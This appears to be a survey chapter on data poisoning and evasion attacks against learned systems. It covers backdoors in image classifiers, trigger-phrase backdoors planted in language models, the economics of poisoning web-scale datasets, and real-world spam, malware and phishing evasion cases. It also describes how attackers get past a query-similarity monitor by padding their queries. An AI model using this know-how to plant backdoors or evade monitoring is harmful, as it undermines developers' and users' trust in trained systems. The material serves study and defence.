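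A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them, and pays a penalty for training points that fall inside the gap or on the wrong side. The attacker wants to add one point that moves this boundary as harmfully as possible. To measure the harm, they keep a separate set of validation examples and add up the hinge loss on it. For an example x with label y (+1 or −1) and score f(x), the hinge loss is

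max(0, 1 − y·f(x)).

It is zero when the classifier is right by a comfortable margin and grows as the score moves the wrong way.

The attacker copies an image from one class and gives it the other class's label. They train the classifier with this image included, find the small change to the image that would raise the validation loss fastest, make that change and update the classifier. They repeat this until the loss stops rising.

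The hard part is predicting how the trained classifier will respond to a change in the poisoned point. A much simpler learner shows the trick. Suppose it estimates a single number w by minimising the squared distances to n clean points and the attacker's point x_c. At the minimum,

(n + 1)w = (sum of the clean points) + x_c,

so moving x_c by one unit moves w by 1/(n + 1), and the attacker knows this without retraining. A support vector machine has similar equations, which involve only the training points on the edge of the gap. They hold as long as no training point changes its role, for instance by moving from the edge to the inside, so the attacker has to take small steps.

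Biggio, Nelson and Laskov trained linear classifiers on 100 digits to tell 7s from 1s, 9s from 8s and 4s from 0s. In the runs they illustrate, one poisoned digit raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack started from a mislabelled copy of a digit, which did much less harm before it was altered. As the attack progressed, each image came to look more like the digit it was falsely labelled as, so the bottom of a 7 labelled "1" straightened out.

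The attacker in this experiment chose the label and knew both the learning algorithm and the training data. The researchers called knowing the training data generally unrealistic, but thought a real attacker could use similar data instead. The training set was also tiny, with fewer images than each image has pixels, and the results varied a lot from run to run. The experiment shows that a carefully chosen point can do far more harm than a random mistake, but a classifier trained on thousands of digits would probably lose less accuracy to one such point.

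### Why the calculation fails for deep networks

The attack on support vector machines solves a small case of the two-level problem described earlier. Its shortcut works because there are few equations and training has a single best solution. For a network with a million weights, the corresponding equations involve a million-by-million table of numbers. Training such a network also usually stops before reaching an exact minimum, and a different random start produces a different network.

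An attacker could instead trace the effect of a poisoned image through every step of training, but would have to repeat this each time they changed the image. *MetaPoison* (2020) calls the exact two-level problem intractable for deep networks and notes that one group had concluded from the failure of earlier methods that such networks resist poisoning better than other learners. By then, other researchers had poisoned deep networks without solving it.

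### Backdoors

An attacker who controls the labels doesn't need a difficult calculation to corrupt the training data. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a customer who pays an outside company to train a network. The customer specifies the network's design and accepts the result if it is accurate enough on a private set of test images. A dishonest trainer can therefore plant a backdoor as long as the network passes this test.

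BadNets first tested an attack on MNIST digits, using a bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner as the trigger. The attacker copied some of the training images, added the trigger, labelled each copied digit as the next one up and trained the network on the copies and originals together. The network then gave the attacker's chosen wrong label to more than 99% of test digits with the trigger. Its error rate on clean digits was 0.48%, slightly lower than the 0.50% of a network trained only on clean images, so a customer who tested it on clean digits would not notice the attack. The attack still worked when only 10% of the training images carried the trigger.

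Gu and colleagues then attacked a system that finds and labels American road signs. They used three triggers about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. Depending on the trigger, the network labelled between 90% and 94% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. It made the same mistake, with 95% confidence, on a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it. Attackers in the earlier sticker experiments had to design a pattern that would fool a network trained on clean data, whereas this attack lets them pick almost any sticker and train the network to react to it.

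The backdoor partly survived retraining. Many developers download a trained network and retrain only its last layers for a new task, a practice called transfer learning. Gu and colleagues retrained their American network this way on clean Swedish signs. The new network labelled 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6% of Swedish signs with the trigger. Before releasing the American network, the attacker could strengthen the connections that responded to the trigger. At one setting, this reduced accuracy on Swedish signs with the trigger to 45.1%, but it also reduced accuracy on clean ones to 68.3%.

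This attacker chooses the labels and runs the training, and Gu and colleagues sometimes had to adjust the training settings before the digit attack worked. Someone who can only slip images into another person's dataset controls neither the labels nor the training, and a person checking the labels would notice stop signs marked as speed limits.

### Poison with correct labels

In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) removed the need for false labels. As in the focused attack on SpamBayes, the attacker wants the classifier to mislabel one particular input, the target, but can't alter it. The attacker leaves poisoned images on the web, where a program may collect them, and a person may then label them correctly.

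The method exploits the network's features, which are the numbers in its second-to-last layer. Write f(x) for the features of image x, t for the target and b for an ordinary image from the class the attacker wants the target to end up in. The attacker looks for a poisoned image p that solves

minimise ‖f(p) − f(t)‖² + β‖p − b‖².

The first term makes the network compute similar features for the poison and the target, and the second keeps the poison looking like b to a person. The attacker sets the balance between them with β. The match in features is called a feature collision. If b is a dog and t is a fish, a person labels the poison "dog", and retraining moves the boundary so that the network classifies the poison as a dog. The fish has almost the same features, so the network usually classifies it as a dog too.

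Shafahi and colleagues tested this attack on a network whose last layer they retrained from scratch on 900 dogs and 900 fish, keeping the other layers fixed. It succeeded on all 1,099 targets, with one poisoned image added for each. Accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, so a defence such as RONI, which looks for a general loss of accuracy, would miss it. The attack succeeded every time partly because the last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could always fit the poisoned image exactly.

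A single poisoned image failed when the researchers retrained the whole network. The earlier layers changed so that the poison no longer shared the target's features, and the target kept its correct label. The researchers therefore used 50 poisoned images made from different originals, each with a copy of the target blended in at 30% opacity. Adding these to the CIFAR-10 training set made the network classify a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time. With aeroplanes and frogs, the attack succeeded 53% of the time for random targets and 70% for the aeroplanes that the network had classified with the lowest confidence.

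The poisoned images are adversarial examples with correct labels, which defenders also use in adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues point out that retraining on them makes the network harder to fool with similar images. As a side effect, the retrained network mislabels the target image.

Their attacker knows the network and its weights but not the training data. This is plausible when developers start from a well-known public network. Even in the harder test, the victim's network had already learned from clean data and received only ten more rounds of training with the poison.

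Zhu (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, dropped the requirement that the attacker know the victim's network. The attack surrounds the target with poisons, rather than placing each one on top of it, so that the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features. If a linear last layer puts all the poisons in one class, it must put any weighted average of them there too. This holds exactly for the network the attacker used, and the attacker hopes it holds roughly in others. *MetaPoison* then approximated the two-level problem well enough to produce the first successful clean-label attack on networks trained from random initial weights. The poisoning survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) makes the same division, listing feature-collision attacks under fine-tuning and *MetaPoison* under training from scratch.

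### What a common test found

These success rates come from very different experiments. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) first recreated the original set-ups, then changed one thing at a time. The feature-collision attack succeeded 92% of the time in its original set-up. The rate fell to 51% when the victim used a more common training algorithm and flipped and cropped the training images, and to 7% when the network was given a mirror image of the target. Some of the supposedly clean images were also too distorted for anyone to recognise a cat in them.

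They then gave every attack the same limits. The attacker could poison 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and change each pixel value by at most 8/255. In the fine-tuning tests, 25 of 2,500 images were poisoned and the victim trained only a last layer. In the tests from scratch, the attacker had 500 poisoned images. The researchers included two backdoor attacks with correct labels and two newer attacks without triggers, Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew. The table shows success rates:

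| Attack | Original set-up | Fine-tuning, known network | Fine-tuning, unknown network | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision (*Poison Frogs*) | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Surrounding the target (Zhu) | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Not recreated | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
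| Witches' Brew | Not recreated | Not tested | Not tested | 26% |

Most of these attacks were nearly harmless against networks the attacker had never seen. But Witches' Brew succeeded about a quarter of the time against networks trained from scratch, and 32% of the time on a second, more varied set of photographs with only 250 poisoned images. The results don't apply to backdoors with false labels, like those in *BadNets*, because every attack in the comparison had to keep the labels plausible.

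### Buying part of a dataset

All these experiments assume that the attacker can get images into the training set. Carlini and colleagues measured what that would cost for datasets that list the web addresses of images. They found which listed domains had lapsed and sorted them by price per image. In 2023, $60 a year would have bought enough of these domains to control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

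Because the captions are fixed, the attacker has to buy images whose captions already contain the label they want. Carlini and colleagues simulated this on their own copy of the dataset, choosing images an attacker could have controlled for $1,000. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the data, made a model mislabel a chosen picture 60% of the time. Replacing the same number made a safety filter flag a harmless picture as unsuitable more than 90% of the time.

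For "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical", researchers bought a few lapsed domains that had hosted images for each of several datasets, then recorded who requested the missing images. They counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker who owned those domains could have poisoned.

Six datasets adopted a check that uses a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The researchers added support for it to the most widely used download program. The check also rejects harmless images, because websites often resize or recompress their pictures. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, nearly all of them presumably harmless. A looser fingerprint that tolerates small changes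 would keep them, but an attacker could design images to fool it. Hashes also can't detect images poisoned before the maintainers first collected them. Three large datasets released after the researchers first published their warning still had no hashes.

Many language models are trained on periodic copies of Wikipedia. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but the copying program works through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article shortly before it is copied. By a cautious estimate, such edits could have got into the copies of 6.5% of English articles, though Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried this on a large scale. Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back for a day so that moderators' corrections could be applied. They notified Wikipedia, whose researchers acknowledged the problem.

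### Guarantees against a number of poisoned examples

Certified defences against poisoning work like those against evasion, except that the guarantee concerns the training data. A certificate against k poisoned examples guarantees that the model would have given an input the same label whatever k examples an attacker had added, though that label may be wrong. Each certificate applies to only one dataset and one input, unlike Kearns and Li's general bound.

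A defender can get such a certificate by dividing the training data into separate parts, training a model on each part and having the models vote. The defender assigns each example to a part based only on its content, so adding one example never moves another. A poisoned example can then affect only one model. Suppose 50 models vote on a photograph, and 35 classify it as a truck and 15 as a car. If an attacker switches nine of the truck votes to car, truck still wins by 26 votes to 24. Switching ten would produce a tie, so the certificate covers up to nine poisoned examples.

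Splitting the training data among the models leaves each with much less to learn from. Even if the vote is unanimous, a defender needs at least 2k + 1 models to tolerate k poisoned examples without a possible tie. With 20 models, a certificate can therefore cover at most nine poisoned examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so each of the 20 models would learn from only 2,500. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that networks trained from scratch on that many CIFAR-10 images generalise poorly. Tolerating the 500 poisoned images in their test would take at least 1,001 models, with about 50 images each.

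Other certificates limit the total damage or cover a narrower attack. Shafahi and colleagues cite a 2017 study of certified defences by Steinhardt and others, which found that modifying 3% of the training data could still reduce accuracy by 11% under strong defences. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025), Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues considered an attacker who can change only labels, and asked how few changes would alter a linear classifier's answer for one input. Finding the exact number is NP-complete, so they calculated lower and upper bounds. The lower bound works as a certificate because no smaller number of changes can succeed.

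### Does the fraction matter?

Researchers usually describe a poisoning attack by its contamination fraction, which suggests that larger datasets are safer because an attacker needs more poison to reach the same fraction. Schwarzschild and colleagues found early signs of problems with this measure when they kept the poisoned share at 1% and changed the size of the dataset. Success rates varied widely, with no consistent trend.

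In October 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested data poisoning on language models. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish, so that a successfully poisoned model would produce gibberish after the trigger.

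The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If success had depended on the fraction, the largest model should have required about twenty times as many poisoned documents as the smallest. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attacker needed.

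A likely reason is that the clean text almost never contains the trigger, so nothing in it counteracts what the model learns from the poisoned documents. Larger models may also learn more from each example. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were significantly more susceptible. These results suggest that certificates would require even more computation, since a voting scheme that tolerated 250 poisoned documents would need at least 501 separately trained language models.

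Souly and colleagues didn't test whether these backdoors survive the safety training that models normally get before release. In a smaller experiment with a different backdoor, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The researchers also tested only simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish or switching to German, and more complicated ones might take more poisoned examples. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, so applying the constant number of poisoned examples to larger models is an extrapolation.

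The number of documents doesn't determine every kind of damage either. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted various shares of a language model's training text and measured how much worse it became at predicting clean text. For a poisoned share ε, the relative loss of quality was approximately

Cεᵃ,

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Here the fraction does matter, because the poison has to outweigh what the clean text teaches about the same thing. They prove that in a smooth model a should be 2, so that halving the poison cuts the damage to a quarter. Their measured exponents weren't whole numbers, which they explain by rare but informative examples in the data. They didn't measure whether any backdoor worked.

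Some hidden behaviours may also depend on the fraction of training data that is poisoned. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack that can make a language model express love of Catholicism when someone mentions Ronald Reagan. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as training on twice as many of each. *Phantom Transfer* concludes that the percentage of poisoned examples matters for this attack, rather than the number. That comparison alone is fairly weak evidence, since the effect might already have reached its maximum with 2,000 poisoned examples.

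### When clean data helps the attacker

In November 2026, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues reported in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can make a fixed amount of poisoned data more effective. They told a language model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. Earlier research had shown that a model can pick up a trait from such data if it starts as a copy of the model that wrote the data.

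A fresh copy trained on these 5,000 lists never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned other names. When they fixed the total at 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest when 30% of them were poisoned and was absent at 0% and 100%.

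They explain this by what the model can infer from the data. In the poisoned examples, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. Training tends to credit the task, because it is a much larger part of the prompt than a name. The clean lists contain the same task without the German trait, which leaves the name as the explanation. In their simplified model, the share of the trait that appears when someone mentions the name is

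1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)].

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The larger the constants a and c, the less credit training assigns to the task and the name, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises this to 76%, while adding unrelated ones (q = 0) has no effect.

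The effect also appeared in a small image classifier. The researchers put a white patch on 500 MNIST digits between 0 and 4, labelled them all "7" and retrained the network on these and some correctly labelled digits of other kinds. The network then misclassified only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. When the researchers added 9,000 clean digits between 0 and 4 to the training data, this rose to 60.5%. Every run had the same number of training steps, so extra training can't explain the difference. Patched digits between 0 and 4 were almost always misclassified as 7s with or without the clean data, but the clean data made the backdoor spread to digits that the attacker had never poisoned.

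In Souly and colleagues' experiments, extra clean text had little effect on the attack's success. Their poisoned documents showed the unwanted behaviour directly after the trigger, so the link between the two was clear. Clean data seems to matter more when the poison is ambiguous. The amount of poison also matters. With 100,000 clean lists, one model needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn to answer in German. Another model learned the trait from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data, which the simplified model doesn't account for.

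Apart from the digit network, Clarke and colleagues tested only two small language models, which they fine-tuned on poison they had made themselves. They didn't test full fine-tuning of larger models, or poison introduced during a model's initial training. If the effect also occurs in those settings, a defender can't clear a suspicious batch of data by training a test model on that batch alone. The defender would have to train the model on the batch together with similar clean data, then test it with the trigger, which defenders usually don't know.

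## Attacks seen in deployed systems, and what practitioners report

Laboratory experiments show what an attacker could do to a classifier, but not whether anyone does it. Most companies say little about attacks on their systems, so the public evidence consists of a few incidents, a detailed analysis of some phishing pages, and surveys of people who build learned systems. In these sources, researchers carried out most of the sophisticated attacks, while criminals mostly used simple tricks.

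### Spammers who vouched for their own mail

Google has published one of the few accounts of criminals trying to poison a filter in use. Bursztein (2018), who led the company's research on abuse, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam", trying to mislead Gmail's filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

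As Huang and colleagues warned, spammers can also be users of a web-based service like Gmail, and an attacker with many accounts can supply many labels. Bursztein mentions black-market forums that routinely sell accounts.

The account gives the method, dates and number of attempts, but omits the number of false reports and whether any attempt changed what the filter let through. It is therefore good evidence that spammers try poisoning, but not that poisoning works. It is only partly relevant to the older dispute among filter developers, because these spammers wanted to get spam delivered, while the dictionary attack on SpamBayes blocks legitimate mail.

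Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples any small group of users can contribute, comparing each new classifier with the old one on the same traffic, and requiring it to pass a test on a fixed set of known messages. The fixed test resembles RONI and would probably miss focused attacks too. Another option is to stop taking labels from users. Securelist, a blog run by the security company Kaspersky, describes a spam model that learns from message headers labelled by the company's existing anti-spam engine. A spammer has to fool that engine to get an example mislabelled.

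Bursztein also describes an evasion attack by a spammer who noticed that when an email contained several copies of a certain kind of attachment, Gmail displayed only the last. The spammer added a first part full of reputable domain names, which is a good-word attack that the recipient never sees. Other criminals sell evasion as a service. Some test a malicious file against all the common antivirus programs, and some disguise it until none detects it and offer a warranty. Their customers get the results of the real detectors, or copies of them, without needing to know how the detectors work.

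Nelson and colleagues imagined a company poisoning a spam filter to suppress a rival's bid. Bursztein gives two related real examples. He reproduces a black-market post about using Google to "take out" a competitor, and describes how a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017. Neither involved a spam filter, but both show that people will abuse a feedback system to harm someone else.

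### Hostile cases in the ATLAS collection

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems. It contains both real attacks and researchers' demonstrations, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how often criminals attack.

The best-known poisoning case in ATLAS is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users got it to post offensive messages. ATLAS treats this as poisoning because Tay learned from its conversations. But users could also tell Tay to repeat a sentence, which doesn't necessarily involve learning. The public record doesn't show how much of Tay's behaviour came from each cause.

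Another case concerns VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files and security companies share the results. Researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had used a program to generate many variants of a single file and uploaded them within a short time. Some variants did not run, but detectors still assigned them to that family. The researchers could document the uploads but only infer their purpose. The uploader may have wanted to corrupt the data that detectors learn from, or may only have been testing the program. The case also doesn't establish that any detector became less accurate.

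Eykholt and colleagues summarise the clearest criminal case, which is an evasion attack. In 2018 two fraudsters in China used high-definition photographs and a deepfake app to make videos of moving faces, then fed the videos to a face-recognition system through a modified phone that bypassed its camera. The system accepted the false identities, and the fraudsters' shell company issued fake tax invoices. Eykholt and colleagues call this closer to brute force than to the attacks in research papers. The fraudsters replaced the whole input with a good forgery, rather than making a small change to an image to cross a decision boundary.

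More recent hostile poisoning is motivated partly by protest. In August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reported a growing online movement to feed misleading or deliberately corrupted material to future AI models. The report is evidence of what the participants want, but not of damage to any model. Their aim is probably difficult to achieve, because general damage to a model, unlike a simple backdoor, depends on the poisoned share of its training text. To make a chatbot useless, the movement would probably have to supply a noticeable share of that text and get it past the developer's data filters.

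### What researchers did to commercial products

In 2019, researchers at Silent Break Security found that Proofpoint, an email security company, was including its spam model's scores in the headers of scanned emails. Eykholt and colleagues recount that the researchers sent many emails through the service, collected the scores and trained a copy of the model. They could then study the copy to design emails that would score well on the original. Papernot and colleagues had tried the same substitute attack on MetaMind, but it was easier against Proofpoint because the researchers received exact scores instead of only labels.

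The flaw received a number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) describes an attacker using the copied model to write emails "that receive preferable scores", with the goal of delivering malicious messages. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. The company said that the copied score was an intermediate result that didn't directly decide what to block, that most customers also used a newer engine that updated in real time and separately for each recipient, and that it changed its spam rules every five minutes. It advised customers to stop their servers from sending bounce messages for invalid addresses, which could reveal the scores to outsiders.

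Neither document reports that a spammer used the method, or measures how much spam it would have got past the complete product. The researchers showed that an outsider could copy part of the system. Proofpoint's reply explains why copying one part might not be enough to get spam through, but the company had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

In July 2019 researchers at Skylight Cyber described a simpler attack on an antivirus product from Cylance, which used a learned model to detect malware. They studied the software and found that it made an exception for certain harmless programs, including a popular video game. Appending text from the game to malicious files changed the verdict on most of several hundred samples. The added text did not affect what the malware did. Cylance replied that this was not a universal bypass, and issued a fix.

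The method resembles the good-word attacks of 2004, but the weakness seems to have come largely from a correction for false positives that the company had added to its model. The case is therefore better evidence of the risk of giving strong weight to something an attacker can copy than of a general weakness in learned malware detectors.

Eykholt and colleagues describe two more cases from ATLAS. Kaspersky's own staff showed that someone who could submit file features to a malware model and see its verdicts could train a substitute model and use it to evade the original. At Clearview AI, which supplies face recognition to police forces, outsiders found source code and passwords on a badly configured server. An attacker could have used these to download the models. Exploiting that mistake required no machine learning, and ordinary security measures would have prevented it.

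Some recent demonstrations target the materials that developers download. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of trained models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's commands. The path resembles the one in *BadNets*, but the effects can go beyond mislabeling road signs.

### Phishing pages that a detector found difficult

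The most detailed evidence on how criminals evade a learned classifier comes from Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues' *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023). They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none involving adversarial examples. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which used deep learning to recognise web pages that imitate well-known brands.

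*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes how a commercial detector of this kind works. The detector compares a page with genuine pages from many brands. If the page matches one exactly, the detector treats it as harmless. Otherwise, it calculates a confidence score for whether the page imitates a brand. It blocks pages with high scores and allows those with low scores, because most pages that look nothing like a known brand are legitimate. Pages in between go to human analysts. A phisher therefore wants a page that looks enough like the bank's to fool a customer, but not enough for the detector to block it.

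In July 2022 the detector studied by Apruzzese and colleagues was uncertain about some 9,000 pages. Most were simply different from anything in its training data, so they are poor evidence of deliberate evasion. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and released 100 phishing pages, for which two of them tried to work out what the phisher had done. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, a 2024 study of how people judge such pages, reprints the counts:

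| Apparent trick | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so some pages combined several tricks. None of the tricks requires a gradient, a substitute model or any knowledge of deep learning. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that low-effort methods known for decades still work against modern detectors, and said they had no evidence of attackers using gradients.

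The conclusion is sound for these pages, but the evidence has three limits. The researchers inferred the tricks from the finished pages, so they can't know whether a phisher blurred a logo to fool a detector or because the phisher had a bad copy of it. The sample also included only pages that the detector was unsure about. Analysts would not have seen a page that the detector confidently rated harmless, so the most successful evasions are the least likely to be in the sample. Finally, one month of data from one company isn't enough to estimate what share of all phishing pages uses these tricks.

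A phishing page that gets past a detector still has to persuade a person, and evasion can make that harder. Draganovic and colleagues showed pages that had evaded a commercial detector to 126 people without mentioning phishing. Some pages deceived nearly everyone, including IT experts, while most people easily recognised others. The 2024 study tested 470 people in two groups and told them to look for phishing. Participants spotted the real evasive pages more often than ordinary phishing pages. Even so, in 35% of the responses to the evasive pages that the researchers analysed, participants judged the pages legitimate. Typing errors exposed a page as phishing far more often than a changed background did.

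### What practitioners say

Surveys can reach companies that never publish their incidents. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed people at 28 organisations. All said the security of their AI systems was important, but only six, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to deal with attacks on machine learning. One participant said the subject "looks futuristic". When asked which attack would hurt their organisation most, participants chose poisoning more often than any other. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the fame of Tay may explain this, so the ranking may not reflect actual risk.

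Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners about attacks they had encountered and attacks they feared (*Machine Learning Security in Industry*, 2022; final version 2023). Practitioners reported few incidents, though these included both poisoning and evasion. Their worries included unreliable decisions, leaks of business information and bias introduced into models. Nothing the researchers measured about an organisation predicted whether it had been exposed to a threat. People who already knew about machine learning security perceived the threats differently from those who didn't, so the answers partly reflect what respondents had read.

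*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) examines whether professionals' concern about attacks depends on their background in security, machine learning or privacy. Such concern can help predict who will pay for defences, but it does not measure how many attacks occur.

A different approach is to ask what outsiders can reach. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, put this question to 271 practitioners and compared the answers with the assumptions in research papers. Only 4.1% of the participants described a system that gave outsiders both the model and the chance to submit inputs, as a white-box evasion attack requires. For black-box evasion the figure was 34.6%. The table compares the number of queries that a system allows with the number that 11 published black-box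 attacks need:

| Number of queries | Published attacks that need this many | Participants whose systems allow this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 0 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 15.6% |

The other 19.1% did not answer. Grosse and colleagues correctly conclude that the query limits researchers mostly study are rare in real systems. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system that allows more. Counting those systems, about 24% of the participants' systems allow enough queries for ten of the 11 attacks.

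The comparison for poisoning has a similar problem, because the older experiments altered far more data than some attacks need. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and in the other three the attacker altered more. Those amounts look unrealistic because 30.3% of the participants used no public data and another 20.4% took less than 10% of their data from public sources. In the later experiments of Carlini and colleagues and of Souly and colleagues, however, attackers succeeded with far less than 0.01% of the data, so a small public share is little protection against a targeted attack or a backdoor. Nearly half of the participants also fine-tuned models from outside their company, which gives an attacker another way to attack.

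Grosse and colleagues recruited 271 participants through personal contacts, social media and online groups, mostly in Europe and North America. Of these, 70 left some questions unanswered. Participants could report only the access they knew about, and a company may never have noticed the access that comes with controlling a web address in its training set.

None of these surveys can give a rate of attacks. One respondent may maintain a single small model and another a filter that classifies millions of messages a day, and a company that doesn't look for poisoning will report that it has never seen any, even if it has been attacked.

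### Why few people used learned intrusion detectors

A lack of reported attacks is uninformative if hardly anyone uses the system. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson asked why network operators rarely used learned anomaly detectors, even though researchers had studied them for years and machine learning had succeeded in other fields. They did not give attacks on the learner as the main reason.

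They argued that machine learning is better at recognising more of what it has already seen than at finding something new, which is what an anomaly detector has to do. Errors also have unusually serious consequences. An online shop that recommends the wrong book loses very little, but every false alarm from an intrusion detector takes up an analyst's time, as Axelsson's figures show. Network traffic varies so much that "normal" is hard to define. Even a correct alarm may show only that some traffic is unusual, and the operator still has to work out whether it is dangerous. Researchers had few good public datasets for testing their detectors, so operators couldn't easily tell which detectors would work.

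Sommer and Paxson discussed evasion but considered the risk small in many settings, because exploiting the details of a particular learner takes time and skill, and most intruders at the time were looking for any vulnerable machine rather than a chosen victim. Their argument is weakest for the organisations with the most to lose, since an intruder with a specific target has more reason to make the effort.

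False positives remained an obstacle in other areas. Draganovic and colleagues wrote in 2023 that companies were slow to add machine learning to phishing detectors because blocking legitimate sites annoys users. Where learned detectors are rare or play a small part, criminals have little reason to study them.

### Do researchers assume too much about attackers?

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that researchers study isolated models, while criminals have to get past whole systems. Their example is Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The first layers block large-scale abuse, including the repeated queries that a black-box attacker would send, and only a small share of events reaches the deep learning model at the bottom. The system also delays its response, so a spammer may not learn which message triggered it. Of the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences accepted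 between 2019 and 2021, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning. Of those 88, 78 considered only deep learning, and three gave any cost in money.

Researchers who measure an attacker's effort usually count queries, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit a solution, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal who is paid by results might well prefer the faster method.

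The objection is stronger for network traffic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that real attackers can't see a deployed intrusion detector's gradients, usually can't query it, and can't change one feature without affecting others closely related to it. It considers it more practical for attackers to make simple changes without knowledge of the model. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) takes a similar view and adds that earlier reviews had ignored how deployed models change over time.

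Eykholt and colleagues tested how much a realistic restriction would hinder an attacker. They first attacked an adversarially trained image classifier 100 times with a white-box method, which needed about 21 queries on average, and 100 times with a black-box method, which needed about 72. They then added a monitor that compared each query with the previous 50 and raised an alarm if two were suspiciously similar. It caught the white-box attacker in 93 runs and the black-box attacker in 87, usually within a few queries. But an attacker could almost always succeed by sending enough ordinary images in between to push earlier queries out of the monitor's memory. This requires many more queries and a guess at how long the memory is, so the monitor makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

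The usual reply is that security engineers test against the worst case because they can't choose their attackers. Barreno and colleagues had already assumed for this reason that the algorithm was public. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which broke seven of nine recently accepted defences, argues that a defence has to withstand both existing and future attacks. Testing a phishing defence only against blurred logos, for example, would give little evidence of how well it would stop next year's attacks.

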